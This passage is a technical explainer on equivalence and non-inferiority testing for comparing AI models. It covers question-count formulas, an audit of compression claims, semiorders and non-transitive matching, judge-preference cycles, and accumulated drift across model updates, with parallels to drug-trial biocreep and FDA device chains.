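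Failing to show equivalence does not prove that the difference exceeds the margin. The 4-bit version of Llama fails because its true drop could be as large as 2.1 points, but its most likely drop is 1.73.

### Showing only that a model is no worse

TOST rejects a model three points better than the original just as it rejects one three points worse. A developer replacing an expensive model with a cheaper one has no reason to object to an improvement, so a non-inferiority test is enough. It uses only the first of the two conditions, that the lower end of the 90% interval is above −m.

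The phrase "similarly safe or safer" in the European code of practice is one-sided in this way. Someone checking whether an API still serves the same model needs to test for changes in both directions, because an unexpected improvement also means that the model has changed.

The developer can plan a non-inferiority test with the formula for detecting a drop, replacing the drop with the margin m. If the two models are truly equal, 80% power requires N = f·(2.49/m)² questions.

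### How many questions does equivalence take?

TOST needs more questions, because two conditions must hold at once. If the true difference is zero, each condition fails with probability 1 − Φ(m/SE − 1.645). The two cannot fail together unless the interval is wider than the whole range from −m to m, so for any larger test these probabilities add up. The power is therefore

2Φ(m/SE − 1.645) − 1.

For a power of 80%, each condition may fail only 10% of the time. The point on the normal curve with 10% above it is 1.28, so m must be 1.645 + 1.28 = 2.93 standard errors, and

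N = f·(2.93/m)².

Singh's formula for TOST uses 0.84 instead of 1.28. That value lets each condition fail 20% of the time, so the two together fail 40% of the time and the power is only 60%. In the appendix that derives the formula, Singh justifies the value 1.645 but does not discuss how to divide the chance of failure between the two conditions. For the two versions of Qwen, with a flip rate of 17.66% and a margin of two points, Singh calculates that 2,730 questions are needed. That number is correct for a non-inferiority test, but TOST with 80% power needs about 3,780.

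The correction adds 39% to every question count Singh published for showing equivalence. With it, showing equivalence within a margin by TOST at 80% power takes about 9% more questions than detecting a difference as large as the margin with a two-sided test, whereas Singh says it takes fewer.

| Flip rate | Questions for a margin of 3 points | 2 points | 1 point | 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
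| 5% | 480 | 1,070 | 4,280 | 17,100 |
| 12% | 1,140 | 2,570 | 10,300 | 41,100 |
| 17.66% | 1,680 | 3,780 | 15,100 | 60,500 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed, just as halving the drop to be detected does. GSM8K, the benchmark in the Qwen example, has 1,319 test questions, too few to show equivalence within even a three-point margin at that flip rate.

These numbers hold only if the two models are equally accurate, and a compressed model rarely matches its original exactly. If the true difference is δ, the interval has to fit into the remaining distance m − |δ|. At a flip rate of 12% and a margin of two points, a true drop of half a point raises the requirement from 2,570 to about 3,300 questions. A drop of one point raises it to 7,400, and a drop of 1.5 points to nearly 30,000. A developer who expects a small loss needs to allow for it when choosing the number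 of questions, or the test will probably fail a model whose loss is within the margin.

### Singh's audit of published claims

Singh examined 17 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original. Seven came from papers that introduce compression methods, seven from developers' model descriptions or blogs, and three from documentation for serving software. He excluded one because the sentence he had recorded did not appear in the source, leaving 16.

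None of the 16 sources declared a margin in advance. Ten stated their claims only in words, such as "negligible" or "matches", and the other six gave a number, but it was the measured result. None released question-by-question results for the tasks behind its claim, so outsiders cannot count the flips or run a paired test on those tasks. Three released such results for other tasks.

Singh could not assess five of the claims because their sources lacked the information he needed. Some left out the number of questions or the original model's score, and two showed their main evidence only in a chart. For the remaining 11, Singh applied a margin of two points and estimated the flip rate from similar comparisons in his collection. Ten had used enough questions. The paper that introduced GPTQ had used 1,838 but needed 2,010. By Singh's formula, it would need only 1,364 if its flip rate were at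 the lower quartile of similar comparisons, so he treated this case as undecided. With the corrected formula, it would need about 1,890 even at that rate, so it falls just short. The other ten still have enough questions under the corrected formula.

Even with enough questions, someone would still have to run the test to find out whether a claim passes. Singh judged only whether the published evidence could support each claim. He called none of them false and thinks several are very probably correct. He also warns against treating 16 sources as representative of the field.

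It is easy to mistake a measured result for a margin. For a while, Singh used each source's largest reported difference in the audit as that source's margin, which made four or five claims look too weakly tested. He withdrew that reading because reporting a difference of 0.15 points does not commit a source to staying within 0.15 points.

Singh proposes that anyone who claims equivalence should do five things:

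- declare the margin before testing
- run a paired equivalence test at that margin
- report the flip rate next to the difference in scores
- compare the number of questions used with the number needed
- release the results for each question.

For a benchmark of a few thousand questions, the last of these takes a file of only a few megabytes.

### Three studies that declared a margin

Some recent studies do set a margin in advance, and they show how much an "equivalent" verdict depends on it.

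Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) used the largest margin, ten points, in *NOLLI*, which tested whether language models solve logic puzzles equally well in English and Korean. They compared each model's scores in the two languages, which is statistically the same problem as comparing two models. For the 12 models with more than 3% overall accuracy, English scores ranged from 2.7 points below to 5.0 points above Korean scores, all within the margin.

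DeepSeek V4 Flash had the largest difference, solving 49.5% of the translated puzzles in English and 44.5% in Korean. With 2,400 puzzles in each language, treated as separate samples, the 90% interval for the difference is 2.6 to 7.4 points. The model is therefore detectably worse in Korean, yet equivalent within a margin of ten points, although it would have failed at a margin of five. On a cipher puzzle whose Korean version requires splitting written syllables into their letters, the same model fell from 74.3% in English to 5.7% in Korean, so equivalence on the translated puzzles is little evidence of equivalence on other tasks.

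Iyer, Khetharpal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs*, used an equivalence margin of five points. They wanted a cheaper model, GPT-5.3-chat, to turn written instructions for a call centre into working software. Another model judged 56.4% of its results valid when GPT-5.3-chat worked from a single long prompt, and 80.6% when an ordinary program did the most error-prone part of the work. The more expensive GPT-5.2 reached 79.8% with the single prompt, which was equivalent to GPT-5.3-chat with the program's help in a paired test on 635 instructions.

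At a margin of two points, a measured difference of 0.8 points on 635 instructions would pass only if fewer than about 3.4% of the judgements differed between the models. The result also depends on the measure. When a program checked whether each result contained exactly the right conditions, GPT-5.3-chat scored 82.2% and GPT-5.2 scored 87.2%, a measured gap that already equals the entire five-point margin.

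Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, had 47 people rate how closely ten models' answers to 62 questions followed an expert's answer. Eight of the models deviated from the expert by 77.6% to 80.5% of the maximum, and ordinary tests found no significant difference among them. Because that did not establish equivalence, the researchers compared all 28 pairs of the eight models using two one-sided tests (TOST), which check whether a difference is smaller than a chosen margin. All 28 pairs passed with a margin of five points, and 24 passed with a margin of three.

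The claim that all 28 pairs are equivalent within five points needs no correction for the number of tests. If one pair truly differs by more, an evaluator can wrongly make the claim only if that pair passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. An evaluator who picks out the pairs that passed when others failed does need to consider how many tests there were.

The other two models, Claude and Gemini, deviated by 47.0% and 49.4%. This 2.4-point gap is smaller than the 2.9-point gap between the two most distant of the eight models, but it varied much more because Claude and Gemini did well on different questions. The published spreads and correlation give it a 90% interval of about −4 to +9 points, so the pair would fail an equivalence test with a margin of five points, even though some pairs with a larger average gap passed.

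### Choosing the margin

The case for a margin should begin with the consequences of the lost accuracy. A drop of two percentage points on a million questions means 20,000 more wrong answers. That may be acceptable if the model suggests film titles, but not if it checks prescriptions.

The same number of points also means different things at different levels of accuracy. Losing two points adds 4% to the errors of a model that is right half the time, but doubles the errors of one that is right 98% of the time. A margin can instead be a share of the original error rate. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (Kim, Zouhar and colleagues, 2026) allowed a difference of 0.5 translation errors per passage, about 20% of the usual 2.3. For a model with 98% accuracy, a 20% margin is 0.4 points. Showing equivalence within 0.4 points takes 25 times as many questions as within two, or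 about 16,000 at a flip rate of 3%.

Another check is to compare the margin with the advantage the model is supposed to keep. If the original beats the next cheaper model by four points, a margin of five would let the compressed version lose that whole advantage and still count as equivalent. Medical researchers set non-inferiority margins for a similar reason, so that a new drug cannot pass if it loses most of the old drug's benefit over a placebo.

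A developer benefits from a wide margin, and no single margin will suit every user. One of the documents in Singh's audit sets no limit because "users might have different tolerances on accuracy impact". For generic drugs, regulators solve this by setting the limits themselves, normally 80% to 125% of the original's average absorption. If no one has that authority over a model, the developer can publish the 90% interval along with the declared margin, so that users can apply a stricter margin without repeating the test. For example, the version of Llama with the 8-bit cache passes at any margin above 1.1 points.

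A wide margin makes equivalence easy to claim. Under the ten-point margin that Choi and colleagues chose for comparing languages, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 would count as equivalent on the English puzzles, although they scored 83.4% and 75.8%. Singh concedes that even his audit, with its two-point margin, was a weak test. But a declared margin at least lets readers see how much loss the developer was willing to accept, and reject the claim if that was too much. When a developer reports only that a difference was not significant, how large a loss could have gone unnoticed depends on the number of questions and the flip rate, which readers often do not know.

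Very low scores can also make equivalence easier to show. A model that solves 2% of the puzzles in one language cannot do ten points worse in another, and Choi and colleagues left such models out of their comparison. The eight models that Aledhari and colleagues found equivalent also scored near the bottom of the scale, with average ratings below 2 out of 5.

Scores within even a strict margin show equivalence only in what the score measures. Kim and colleagues had professional translators rate Korean translations of whole documents. Some translations came from a single system, while others mixed passages from several, which made them inconsistent. The average ratings were 86.1 and 86.9 out of 100, clearly equivalent within the declared margin of three points. But when raters saw matching extracts of both kinds side by side, they correctly picked the one from a single system 87.3% of the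 time. They had scored each passage on a form with no place to record that the passages didn't fit together.

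## Why can A match B and B match C when A does not match C?

Suppose three models answer the same 1,000 questions. Model A gets 70.0% right, model B 71.5% and model C 73.0%. In each pair, one model is right and the other wrong on about 10% of the questions. The standard error of each difference is then about √(0.1/1,000), or 1 point, so a gap must exceed about 1.96 points to be significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 1.5-point gaps between A and B and between B and C are not significant, but the 3-point gap between A and C is.

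McNemar's exact test gives the same results. If 101 answers flip between A and B, with 58 of the flips in B's favour, two equally accurate models would produce a split at least that uneven about 16% of the time. If 100 answers flip between A and C, with 65 in C's favour, two equally accurate models would produce a split at least as uneven as 65 to 35 only about 0.4% of the time.

A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. Unlike "taller than", "not significantly different from" is not transitive. A developer who forgets this may conclude that A and C are equally good because both match B, although the answers already collected show that C is better.

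### Luce's semiorders

Economists usually assume that indifference is transitive. If a person doesn't care whether she gets x or y, and doesn't care whether she gets y or z, she shouldn't care whether she gets x or z. According to Suzuki's *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (2010), the economist Armstrong was one of the first to dispute this, in 1939. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce then developed a mathematical theory of the exceptions in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956).

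In Luce's example, which Suzuki reproduces, a person prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Someone prepares 401 cups, numbered from 0 to 400. Cup 0 contains one cube of sugar, and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, up to five cubes in cup 400. The drinker can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so he has no preference between them. If indifference were transitive, he would have no preference between cup 0 and cup 400 either, but he prefers cup 0.

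Suppose he notices a difference only when it is more than half a cube, or 50 steps. Cup 0 then matches cup 50, and cup 50 matches cup 51, but cup 0 does not match cup 51.

Luce replaced the usual assumption with weaker axioms that allow such cases, and called an ordering that satisfies them a semiorder. He showed that semiorders are substantially equivalent to a theory in which every option has a value and a just-noticeable difference. Scott and Suppes (1958), in *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*, simplified his axioms to three. If "W beats X" means that W is noticeably better than X, they are:

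- Nothing beats itself.
- If W beats X and Y beats Z, then W beats Z or Y beats X.
- If W beats X and X beats Y, then any other item Z either loses to W or beats Y.

The last two follow from a fixed threshold. If W beats X and Y beats Z, whichever of X and Z has the lower value must lose to both W and Y. If W beats X and X beats Y, W's value is more than two thresholds above Y's, so no item can be within one threshold of both.

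Scott and Suppes proved that the connection also runs the other way. Whenever a finite set of items satisfies the three axioms, it is possible to give each item a value u and choose a positive threshold δ such that

x beats y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + δ.

Two items match when their values differ by no more than δ. In the opening example, the values are the scores and δ is 1.96 points, so A matches B and B matches C, but C beats A.

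Beating is transitive in a semiorder, even though matching is not. If W beats X and X beats Z, the second axiom implies that W beats Z or X beats X. Nothing beats itself, so W beats Z.

Several other mathematical models allow for imperfect discrimination. In *On Nontransitive Indifference*, Roberts (1969) observes that people's indifference is typically not transitive and shows that most of these models are equivalent. He also gives algorithms for calculating the items' values from the comparisons.

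### When each pair has its own threshold

Paired benchmark comparisons can break the second axiom because the threshold for telling two models apart depends on the flip rate between them. Suppose two companies each have a model that gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and a compressed copy that gets 690 right. Between each original and its copy, 2% of the answers flip, but 20% flip between models from different companies.

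| Comparison | Gap | Flip rate | Smallest gap the test reports | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either original against its own copy | 1 point | 2% | 0.9 points | difference |
| Either original against the other company's copy | 1 point | 20% | 2.8 points | no difference |

Each original beats its own copy, so by the second axiom at least one of them should also beat the other company's copy, but neither does. The threshold here depends on which two models are being compared. Giving each model its own threshold wouldn't help, because the copy that is easier to beat would still have to lose to both originals.

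A leaderboard that gives each model a single error bar can't reproduce the results of paired tests. Two models with overlapping error bars may still differ clearly when an evaluator compares them question by question.

### Which kinds of sameness carry over

Several relations between models sound alike but behave differently when someone chains them together:

| Relation that holds between A and B, and between B and C | Must it hold between A and C? | What is certain about A and C |
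|---|---|---|
| Same output distribution on every prompt | yes | same output distribution |
| Same expected score | yes | same expected score |
| Expected scores differ by at most m | no | they differ by at most 2m |
| Total variation distance is at most d | no | it is at most 2d |
| A test finds no significant difference | no | nothing |

If the expected scores of A and B differ by at most m points, and those of B and C also differ by at most m, then those of A and C can differ by at most 2m. With a margin of two points, A, B and C could have expected scores of 70%, 72% and 74%, so that A and C differ by the maximum of four points. The scores could also be 70%, 72% and 70%, in which case A and C are equal.

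The last row has no such bound, because a test with few questions can miss a difference of almost any size. The evaluator can get a bound by using TOST, the procedure for showing that a difference is smaller than a margin. If A and B pass at a margin of m, and so do B and C, the evaluator may claim that A and C differ by less than 2m, and the chance of making this claim wrongly is still at most 5%. This is because if A and C really differ by 2m or more, at least one of the two tested pairs must differ by m or more, and that pair passes at most 5% of the time.

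Comparing A and C directly usually gives a tighter bound on their difference than combining the results for A and B and for B and C. In the opening example, the 90% interval for each neighbouring pair runs from −0.1 to 3.1 points, so both pairs pass at a margin of 3.5 points. Together, these results show that A and C are less than 7 points apart. The direct interval for A and C runs from 1.4 to 4.6 points, so they fail at a margin of 3.5, but the upper bound on their difference drops from 7 points to 4.6. The direct comparison uses answers already collected.

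A developer who wants ties to be transitive could sort models into fixed bands, for example by rounding their scores to whole points. Models scoring 70.6% and 71.4% would then both count as 71%. But models scoring 71.4% and 71.6% would count as different, even though a benchmark would need a very large number of questions to tell them apart.

### Using a third item to separate two that match

In the coffee example, the drinker can't tell cup 0 from cup 1 by comparing them directly, but can tell them apart using cup 51, which matches cup 1 but not cup 0. The philosopher Nelson Goodman based a criterion of identity on this idea, under which two appearances are the same only if they match exactly the same others.

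In a semiorder, the third item can also show which of the two is better. The drinker prefers cup 0 to cup 51 but has no preference between cup 1 and cup 51, so cup 0 must rank above cup 1. Luce's derived ordering uses such evidence to rank items that match when compared directly. A list of matches alone contains much of this information. *On the Compatibility Between a Graph and a Simple Order* (Roberts, 1968) shows that if any ordering fits the matches, it is essentially unique. The matches can't show which end of the ordering is better, because reversing the ordering leaves them all unchanged.

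With a fixed threshold of two points and no noise, this would separate models only 0.1 points apart, provided the evaluator had a reference model that scored within two points of one but not the other. In the opening example, comparing A and B with C would show that B is better than A.

Benchmark scores are noisy, however, and C adds no information about the difference between A and B. C leads A by 3.0 points and B by 1.5 points, and the difference between those leads is 1.5 points, the same gap that the direct comparison found. The standard error is also the same, because C's results cancel on every question. The gap between A and B therefore does not become significant just because C differs significantly from A and not from B.

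If people vote on pairs of answers and all three models are close in quality, comparing A and B through C takes about four times as many votes in total as comparing them directly with the same precision. The indirect comparison requires votes on A against C and on B against C, and the errors of both results add up.

The pattern also often arises by chance. If all three models are identical and each pair has the same flip rate, two-sided tests will detect a difference in exactly one pair about 9% of the time. The risk is greater if C is truly better than A and B by exactly the smallest gap that the test counts as a difference. Each comparison with C then detects a difference about half the time, so even if A and B are identical, C will match only one of them in a third of such experiments. A reference model whose gap is near the threshold would best help a noiseless observer tell two models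 apart, but in a noisy test it is also the most likely to separate two identical models by chance.

An evaluator can check whether the pattern is real by repeating all the comparisons with new questions. If A and B have the same output distribution, C should test as different from A alone as often as from B alone. In that case, if C tested as different from exactly one of them in ten repetitions, that one would be A in nine or more of the ten only 1.1% of the time. However, the pattern may not repeat reliably even when the differences are real. If the true accuracies in the opening example were 70.0%, 71.5% and 73.0%, the same three test results would appear together in only about 27% of repetitions. It is usually better to pool the new answers and compare A with B directly.

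Human judgements also vary from one occasion to the next. In *Homogeneous Families of Semiorders and the Theory of Probabilistic Consistency*, Roberts (1969) therefore studies families of semiorders, which can represent several people's preferences or one person's at different times. He asks when such a family is consistent and finds that almost all the conditions he examines are equivalent.

### Is looking the same really not transitive?

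Philosophers disagree about whether matching fails to be transitive in experience itself. In 1975 Crispin Wright argued that transitivity must fail, because a series of changes too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. Timothy Williamson's *Identity and Discrimination* (1990) defines two things as indiscriminable to someone who cannot come to know that they are different. On this account, a person may be unable to know that A differs from B or that B differs from C, yet know that A differs from C.

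Graff (1997), in *The Phenomena of Vagueness*, argues against Wright. She imagines 30 colour patches in a row. Each looks the same as its neighbours, but patch 1 looks red and patch 30 looks orange. If two patches look the same and one looks red, surely the other looks red too. Applying this principle 29 times implies that patch 30 looks red. Graff thinks the principle is close to a truism, so she rejects the description of the patches instead.

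Her case relies partly on an argument from the philosopher Frank Jackson. When an observer sees the pairs one after another, patch 15 may look slightly different next to patch 14 than it does next to patch 16. If so, the two matches involve different appearances of patch 15, and they don't show that patch 14 matches patch 16. For the same reason, comparing Michael's height with Graham's in 1990, and Graham's with Dan's in 1985, doesn't settle whether Michael is taller than Dan in 1995.

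Seeing all the patches at once would avoid this problem, and most philosophers think each patch would still match the next. A spectrum that seems to change continuously appears to prove this, since any two neighbouring strips should look the same if they are narrow enough. Graff replies that continuity doesn't require neighbouring strips to match. An object moving continuously need not stay in one place for any length of time. Its motion is continuous if we can make the distance it covers as small as we like by choosing a short enough interval. Colour can likewise seem to change continuously even if no two neighbouring strips look exactly the same.

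She admits that a stronger version of the argument is valid. If every sufficiently narrow strip looks uniform, the two halves of each strip must look the same, and matching can't be transitive across the whole spectrum. But she doubts that narrow strips really look uniform. She concludes that either no change of colour really looks continuous, or people have unlimited powers of discrimination. Either way, the principle about red can stand. In *Phenomenal Continua and the Sorites* (2001), cited under her later name, Fara, she defends the transitivity of looking the same against what she calls widespread philosophical opinion. Diana Raffman has also questioned whether perceptual matching is non-transitive.

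Speaks (2009), in *Intentionalism and phenomenal continua*, points out that if a long series of this kind is possible, a series with only three members must be possible too. If patch n is the first that looks different from patch 1, the three members are patch 1, patch n − 1 and patch n. This makes the usual view less obvious, because many people readily accept the long series but find it harder to imagine three experiences where only the outer two look different.

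De Clercq and Horsten (2004) defend Wright in *Perceptual Indiscriminability*. They argue that Graff misunderstood what Wright meant by a phenomenal continuum, and that people's powers of discrimination are finite. They say these limits, given a plausible physical assumption, imply that such continua are possible.

For models, part of Jackson's objection is easy to test. If an evaluator runs B once against A and again against C, B's answers may change between the two runs, as a patch's appearance may change beside different neighbours. This can't explain the opening example, where each model has only one set of answers. "Not significantly different" is not transitive there because it describes what the evidence can establish, as Williamson's indiscriminability does. Fara's truism about appearances does hold for the measured scores. If A and B have exactly the same score, and B and C do too,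 then so do A and C.

### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

A cycle is stranger than a chain of matches, because a semiorder can't contain a cycle. Beating is transitive in a semiorder, so if A beats B and B beats C, C can't beat A, however large the threshold is.

Win rates can nevertheless form a cycle even if the judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose one judge ranks the answers of three models on three equally common kinds of prompt:

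| Prompt | Best answer | Middle answer | Worst answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | A | B | C |
| Letters | B | C | A |
| Translation | C | A | B |

A beats B on programming and translation, B beats C on programming and letters, and C beats A on letters and translation. Each of these win rates is 67%. The judge is consistent within each kind of prompt, but her choices don't give an overall ranking of the three models.

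Rank tests can also produce cycles. These tests compare two sets of ratings by how often a rating from one set is higher than a rating from the other. Suppose A's answers receive ratings of 2, 4 and 9 equally often, B's receive 1, 6 and 8, and C's receive 3, 5 and 7. A's rating is higher than B's in five of the nine possible pairs, B's is higher than C's in five of nine, and C's is higher than A's in five of nine. All three models have an average rating of 5, so there is no true difference for a test of averages to detect.

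*A transitive test is a test for a univariate parameter* explains that tests on a single summary number, such as a mean or a median, can't produce cycles because numbers have a fixed order. Conversely, apart from some unusual mathematical cases, any test that always gives a transitive order must compare a single number. This applies only to the order of the models. The opening example compares averages, so it can't produce a cycle, but "no significant difference" still isn't transitive.

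Comparisons of benchmark scores are guaranteed not to form a cycle only if the evaluator uses the same results for a model in every comparison. If the evaluator reruns the models for each pair, random variation can make A score higher than B, B higher than C and C higher than A.

Language models that act as judges sometimes contradict themselves when comparing answers to a single prompt. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested two OpenAI models released in 2023, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. For each instruction, the judge compared answers from three other chatbots in pairs, with each pair presented in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4.0% of the instructions when the three chatbots differed clearly in quality, and on 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on between 20.9%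 and 22.9% of the instructions in all four groups of chatbots tested.

A judge who tossed a coin for each of three comparisons would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo's results are not far below that. Xu and colleagues suspect that it could not distinguish the answers by quality, so its preferences came mostly from biases such as favouring an answer because of its position. Their count also treats a 49% preference the same as a 0% one, so when answers are nearly tied, a tiny shift can create or remove a cycle. Changing the judge's instructions doesn't seem to solve the problem, as *ELSPR* (2025) reports that earlier attempts with six prompt templates brought only limited improvement.

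These contradictions mostly disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over all the instructions. They found no complete cycle of win rates among 20 chatbots, although a few appeared when they showed each pair only once in a random order. But win rates can be inconsistent without forming a cycle. If A beats C in 60% of comparisons and B beats C in 55%, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A will beat B in about 55%. The win rates based on the judge's choices often differed from such predictions, and the ranking of the chatbots changed depending on which one the others were compared against.

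To reduce this problem, Xu and colleagues compared every chatbot with every other and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to all the results. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which uses human votes, rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. They also proposed choosing each opponent based on the results so far, which cuts the number of comparisons needed to add a chatbot to a list of 20 from 19 to about five.

If three models are equally good and each pair is judged with separate votes, the measured win rates will form a cycle about 25% of the time, just like the coin tosses, so such a cycle is no reason to give up on a single ranking. A cycle in which all three wins are significant in two-sided tests would occur by chance only about once in 32,000 experiments, and would be strong evidence that the judges' preferences can't be reduced to one scale.

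## How far can a model drift through updates that each pass the test?

Developers often compare each new version of a model only with the version it replaces. "No significant difference" is not transitive, so the model can slowly get worse even if every new version passes this comparison.

### Ten updates that each cost 0.2 points

Suppose a developer updates a model ten times, and each update lowers its true accuracy by 0.2 points. The developer tests each update on 2,000 questions, and 10% of the answers flip, the rate that Kübler and colleagues consider typical of a compressed model and its original. The example assumes that the questions are independent, that the developer uses new ones for each update, and that the measured differences follow a normal distribution.

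The standard error of each comparison is √(0.1/2,000), or 0.71 points, so a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate raises an alarm only if the measured drop is larger than 1.16 points. An update that lowers the true score by 0.2 points triggers an alarm about 9% of the time. Ten such updates have a 60% chance of triggering at least one alarm, but ten harmless updates have a 40% chance, so a single alarm is weak evidence that anything is wrong.

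Testing for equivalence instead does not solve the problem. With a margin of two points, each update passes about 74% of the time on 2,000 questions and more than 99.9% of the time on 10,000. These passes are correct, since each update lowers the score by less than two points. A larger test therefore makes the whole series more likely to pass. Ten updates that each stay just within the margin can lower the score by almost 20 points.

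After the tenth update, the model is two points worse than the first version. Comparing these two versions directly on 2,000 questions would reveal the drop about 75% of the time if 15% of the answers flip between them. The chance depends on how the flips from different updates overlap:

| Flip rate between first and last version | When this would happen | Chance of detecting the 2-point drop |
|---|---|---|
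| 10% | the same nearly tied questions flip back and forth | 88% |
| 15% | most flips affect the same questions | 75% |
| 45% | every question is equally likely to flip at each update | 38% |

The developer could also add up the ten measured drops. If each drop was measured on different questions, their errors add up too, and the total has a standard error of 2.2 points. The developer would then detect the two-point loss only 23% of the time, despite using 20,000 questions. If the developer instead asks the same 2,000 questions every time and saves each version's answers, the ten drops add up exactly to the gap between the first and last scores, because the scores in between cancel out.

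### A limit on the total drift

The same reasoning applies to output distributions. Let P₀, P₁, …, P_k be the output distributions of successive versions for the same prompt, and suppose that the total variation distance between neighbouring versions is at most ε. For any event E, such as "the answer is Canberra",

P₀(E) − P_k(E) = [P₀(E) − P₁(E)] + [P₁(E) − P₂(E)] + … + [P_{k−1}(E) − P_k(E)].

Each bracket is at most ε, so the sum is at most kε. Because this holds for every event, the distance between the first and last versions is at most kε.

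Cryptographers use this reasoning in the hybrid argument. To prove that no practical test can tell two distributions apart, they construct a chain of k small steps from one to the other. A test that distinguished the two ends by an advantage of δ would have to distinguish at least one neighbouring pair by δ/k or more, and they show that no practical test can do that. The argument works because the per-step bound ε is usually so small in cryptography that kε is negligible even after a million steps. For updates to a model, ε might be 0.01. After 100 updates the bound would then reach 1, the largest possible distance, and no longer rule anything out.

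How far a model drifts depends on the direction of its updates. Toy model A answers "Canberra" 60% of the time and "Sydney" 30% of the time. If each update moves one percentage point from Canberra to Sydney, the tenth version answers "Canberra" 50% of the time, and its distance from A is 0.1, the most that ten such updates can produce. If five of the ten updates instead move a point from Sydney back to Canberra, the tenth version is identical to A.

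Losses accumulate when something pushes every update in the same direction, for example when a developer keeps looking for cheaper ways to run the model. Unrelated errors partly cancel. If each update randomly raises or lowers accuracy by 0.2 points, the typical change is about 0.6 points after ten updates and two points after 100, compared with 20 points if all 100 updates lowered accuracy. Losses from earlier compression carry over when a developer keeps modifying the compressed version, but not when they make each compressed version from the same full-precision original.

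Choosing among candidates can also make losses accumulate. An update whose true loss equals the margin has at most a 5% chance of passing a non-inferiority test. But if a developer tests 20 such updates, each on new questions, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64%.

If a model keeps drifting in the same direction, the drift is easier to detect by comparing versions that are further apart. After ten equal updates, the difference is ten times as large as after one, so comparing the first and last versions takes about a hundredth as many answers as comparing consecutive versions, if the noise stays the same.

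### Biocreep in drug trials

Medical researchers call this kind of drift biocreep. *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes it as a process in which a slightly inferior treatment passes a non-inferiority trial and becomes the standard of comparison for the next generation of trials.

Regulators try to limit the loss by restricting the margin. According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (2014), US and European guidelines typically aim to preserve at least half of the older drug's effect, and require a narrower margin if losing half would be too much for patients. Suppose a drug prevents four migraine days a month compared with a placebo. If each new drug keeps only half of the previous one's effect, the second prevents two days and the third prevents one. The study examined registered and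 published trials and concluded that the margins do not protect against such losses on average. It adds that researchers may choose wide margins to avoid the time and cost of very large trials.

Flaws in a trial can make drift more likely. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* (2020) considers patients who switch to the other treatment during a trial, which makes the two groups more alike. If 10% of patients switch and researchers still count them in their original groups, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. In the article's example of four successive trials, the last treatment is 40% less effective than the original.

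If each new treatment is worse than the last by exactly the margin, and the trials are independent, the chance that all four pass is about four in ten million at an error rate of 2.5%, and one in 10,000 at 10%. A long series of losses that large is therefore unlikely even in flawed trials. Smaller losses are the greater danger, because a treatment that is only slightly worse than the last has a good chance of passing.

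*A victim of its own progress* (2026) recommends basing the margin at least partly on the older drug's own placebo-controlled trials, not only on its result in a later comparison with another drug. The article calls the risk "not theoretical" for migraine prevention, because several approved drugs have similar but not identical effects. This shows that the conditions for drift exist, but it does not measure drift.

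### Simulated updates to medical software

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same problem for AI models that diagnose patients. In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed letting companies release updates without a new review if they followed a procedure agreed in advance, and it issued final guidance on such plans in 2024 (*Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, 2026). The 2019 proposal did not specify how the procedure should decide which updates to accept, so Feng and colleagues simulated several rules.

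Each model was evaluated on its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). An update was acceptable if it lowered neither measure by more than five percentage points and raised at least one. In the first simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which measure fell. Each update was acceptable on its own, but every two updates together lowered both measures by 1.25 points.

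Feng and colleagues designed a simulation to cause biocreep. A rule that compared each proposal only with the last approved model consistently led to it, and the final model was significantly worse than the first on both measures. Rules that required each proposal to be acceptable compared with every previously approved model kept the drift under control. Because the simulation was designed to cause biocreep, it shows that the first rule can fail but not how often it would fail in practice.

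In the second simulation, the proposed models improved for 15 rounds and then alternately got worse and better for ten rounds at a time. Comparing each proposal only with the first model gave the worst results. Once the models had improved well beyond the first one, a proposal could lose most of the gains and still pass, so this rule accepted almost every proposal. Comparing each proposal with the last approved model gave the best average performance here. Feng and colleagues attribute this to its more lenient significance level, which let it approve good updates more readily than the rules that compared each proposal with all earlier models.

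Those rules also had to limit errors over a long series of tests. One of them allowed an expected 0.2 bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds. Each test used up part of this allowance, which was restored once the test left the window. With an unlimited window, the allowance would never recover, and the rule would eventually have little power to approve even good updates. Feng and colleagues proved these guarantees for a patient population that stays the same. They advise against relying on the rules if the population changes so much that the ranking of the models keeps changing.

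### Chains of equivalent medical devices

Under the FDA's 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer can get a device onto the US market by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to an older one, called its predicate. The predicate may have been cleared in the same way, forming a chain of devices. Pai (2021), in *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States*, points out that such chains can quickly obscure how a manufacturer established equivalence.

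*Left to Their Own Devices* (2010) gives an example of how far a chain of predicates can go. A test cleared in 2008 identifies where a tumour started. Its predicate was software from 2005 that helps diagnose autoimmune disorders, and that software's predicate was a 1995 system that screens for illegal drugs. All three use a computer program to compare a sample with a database.

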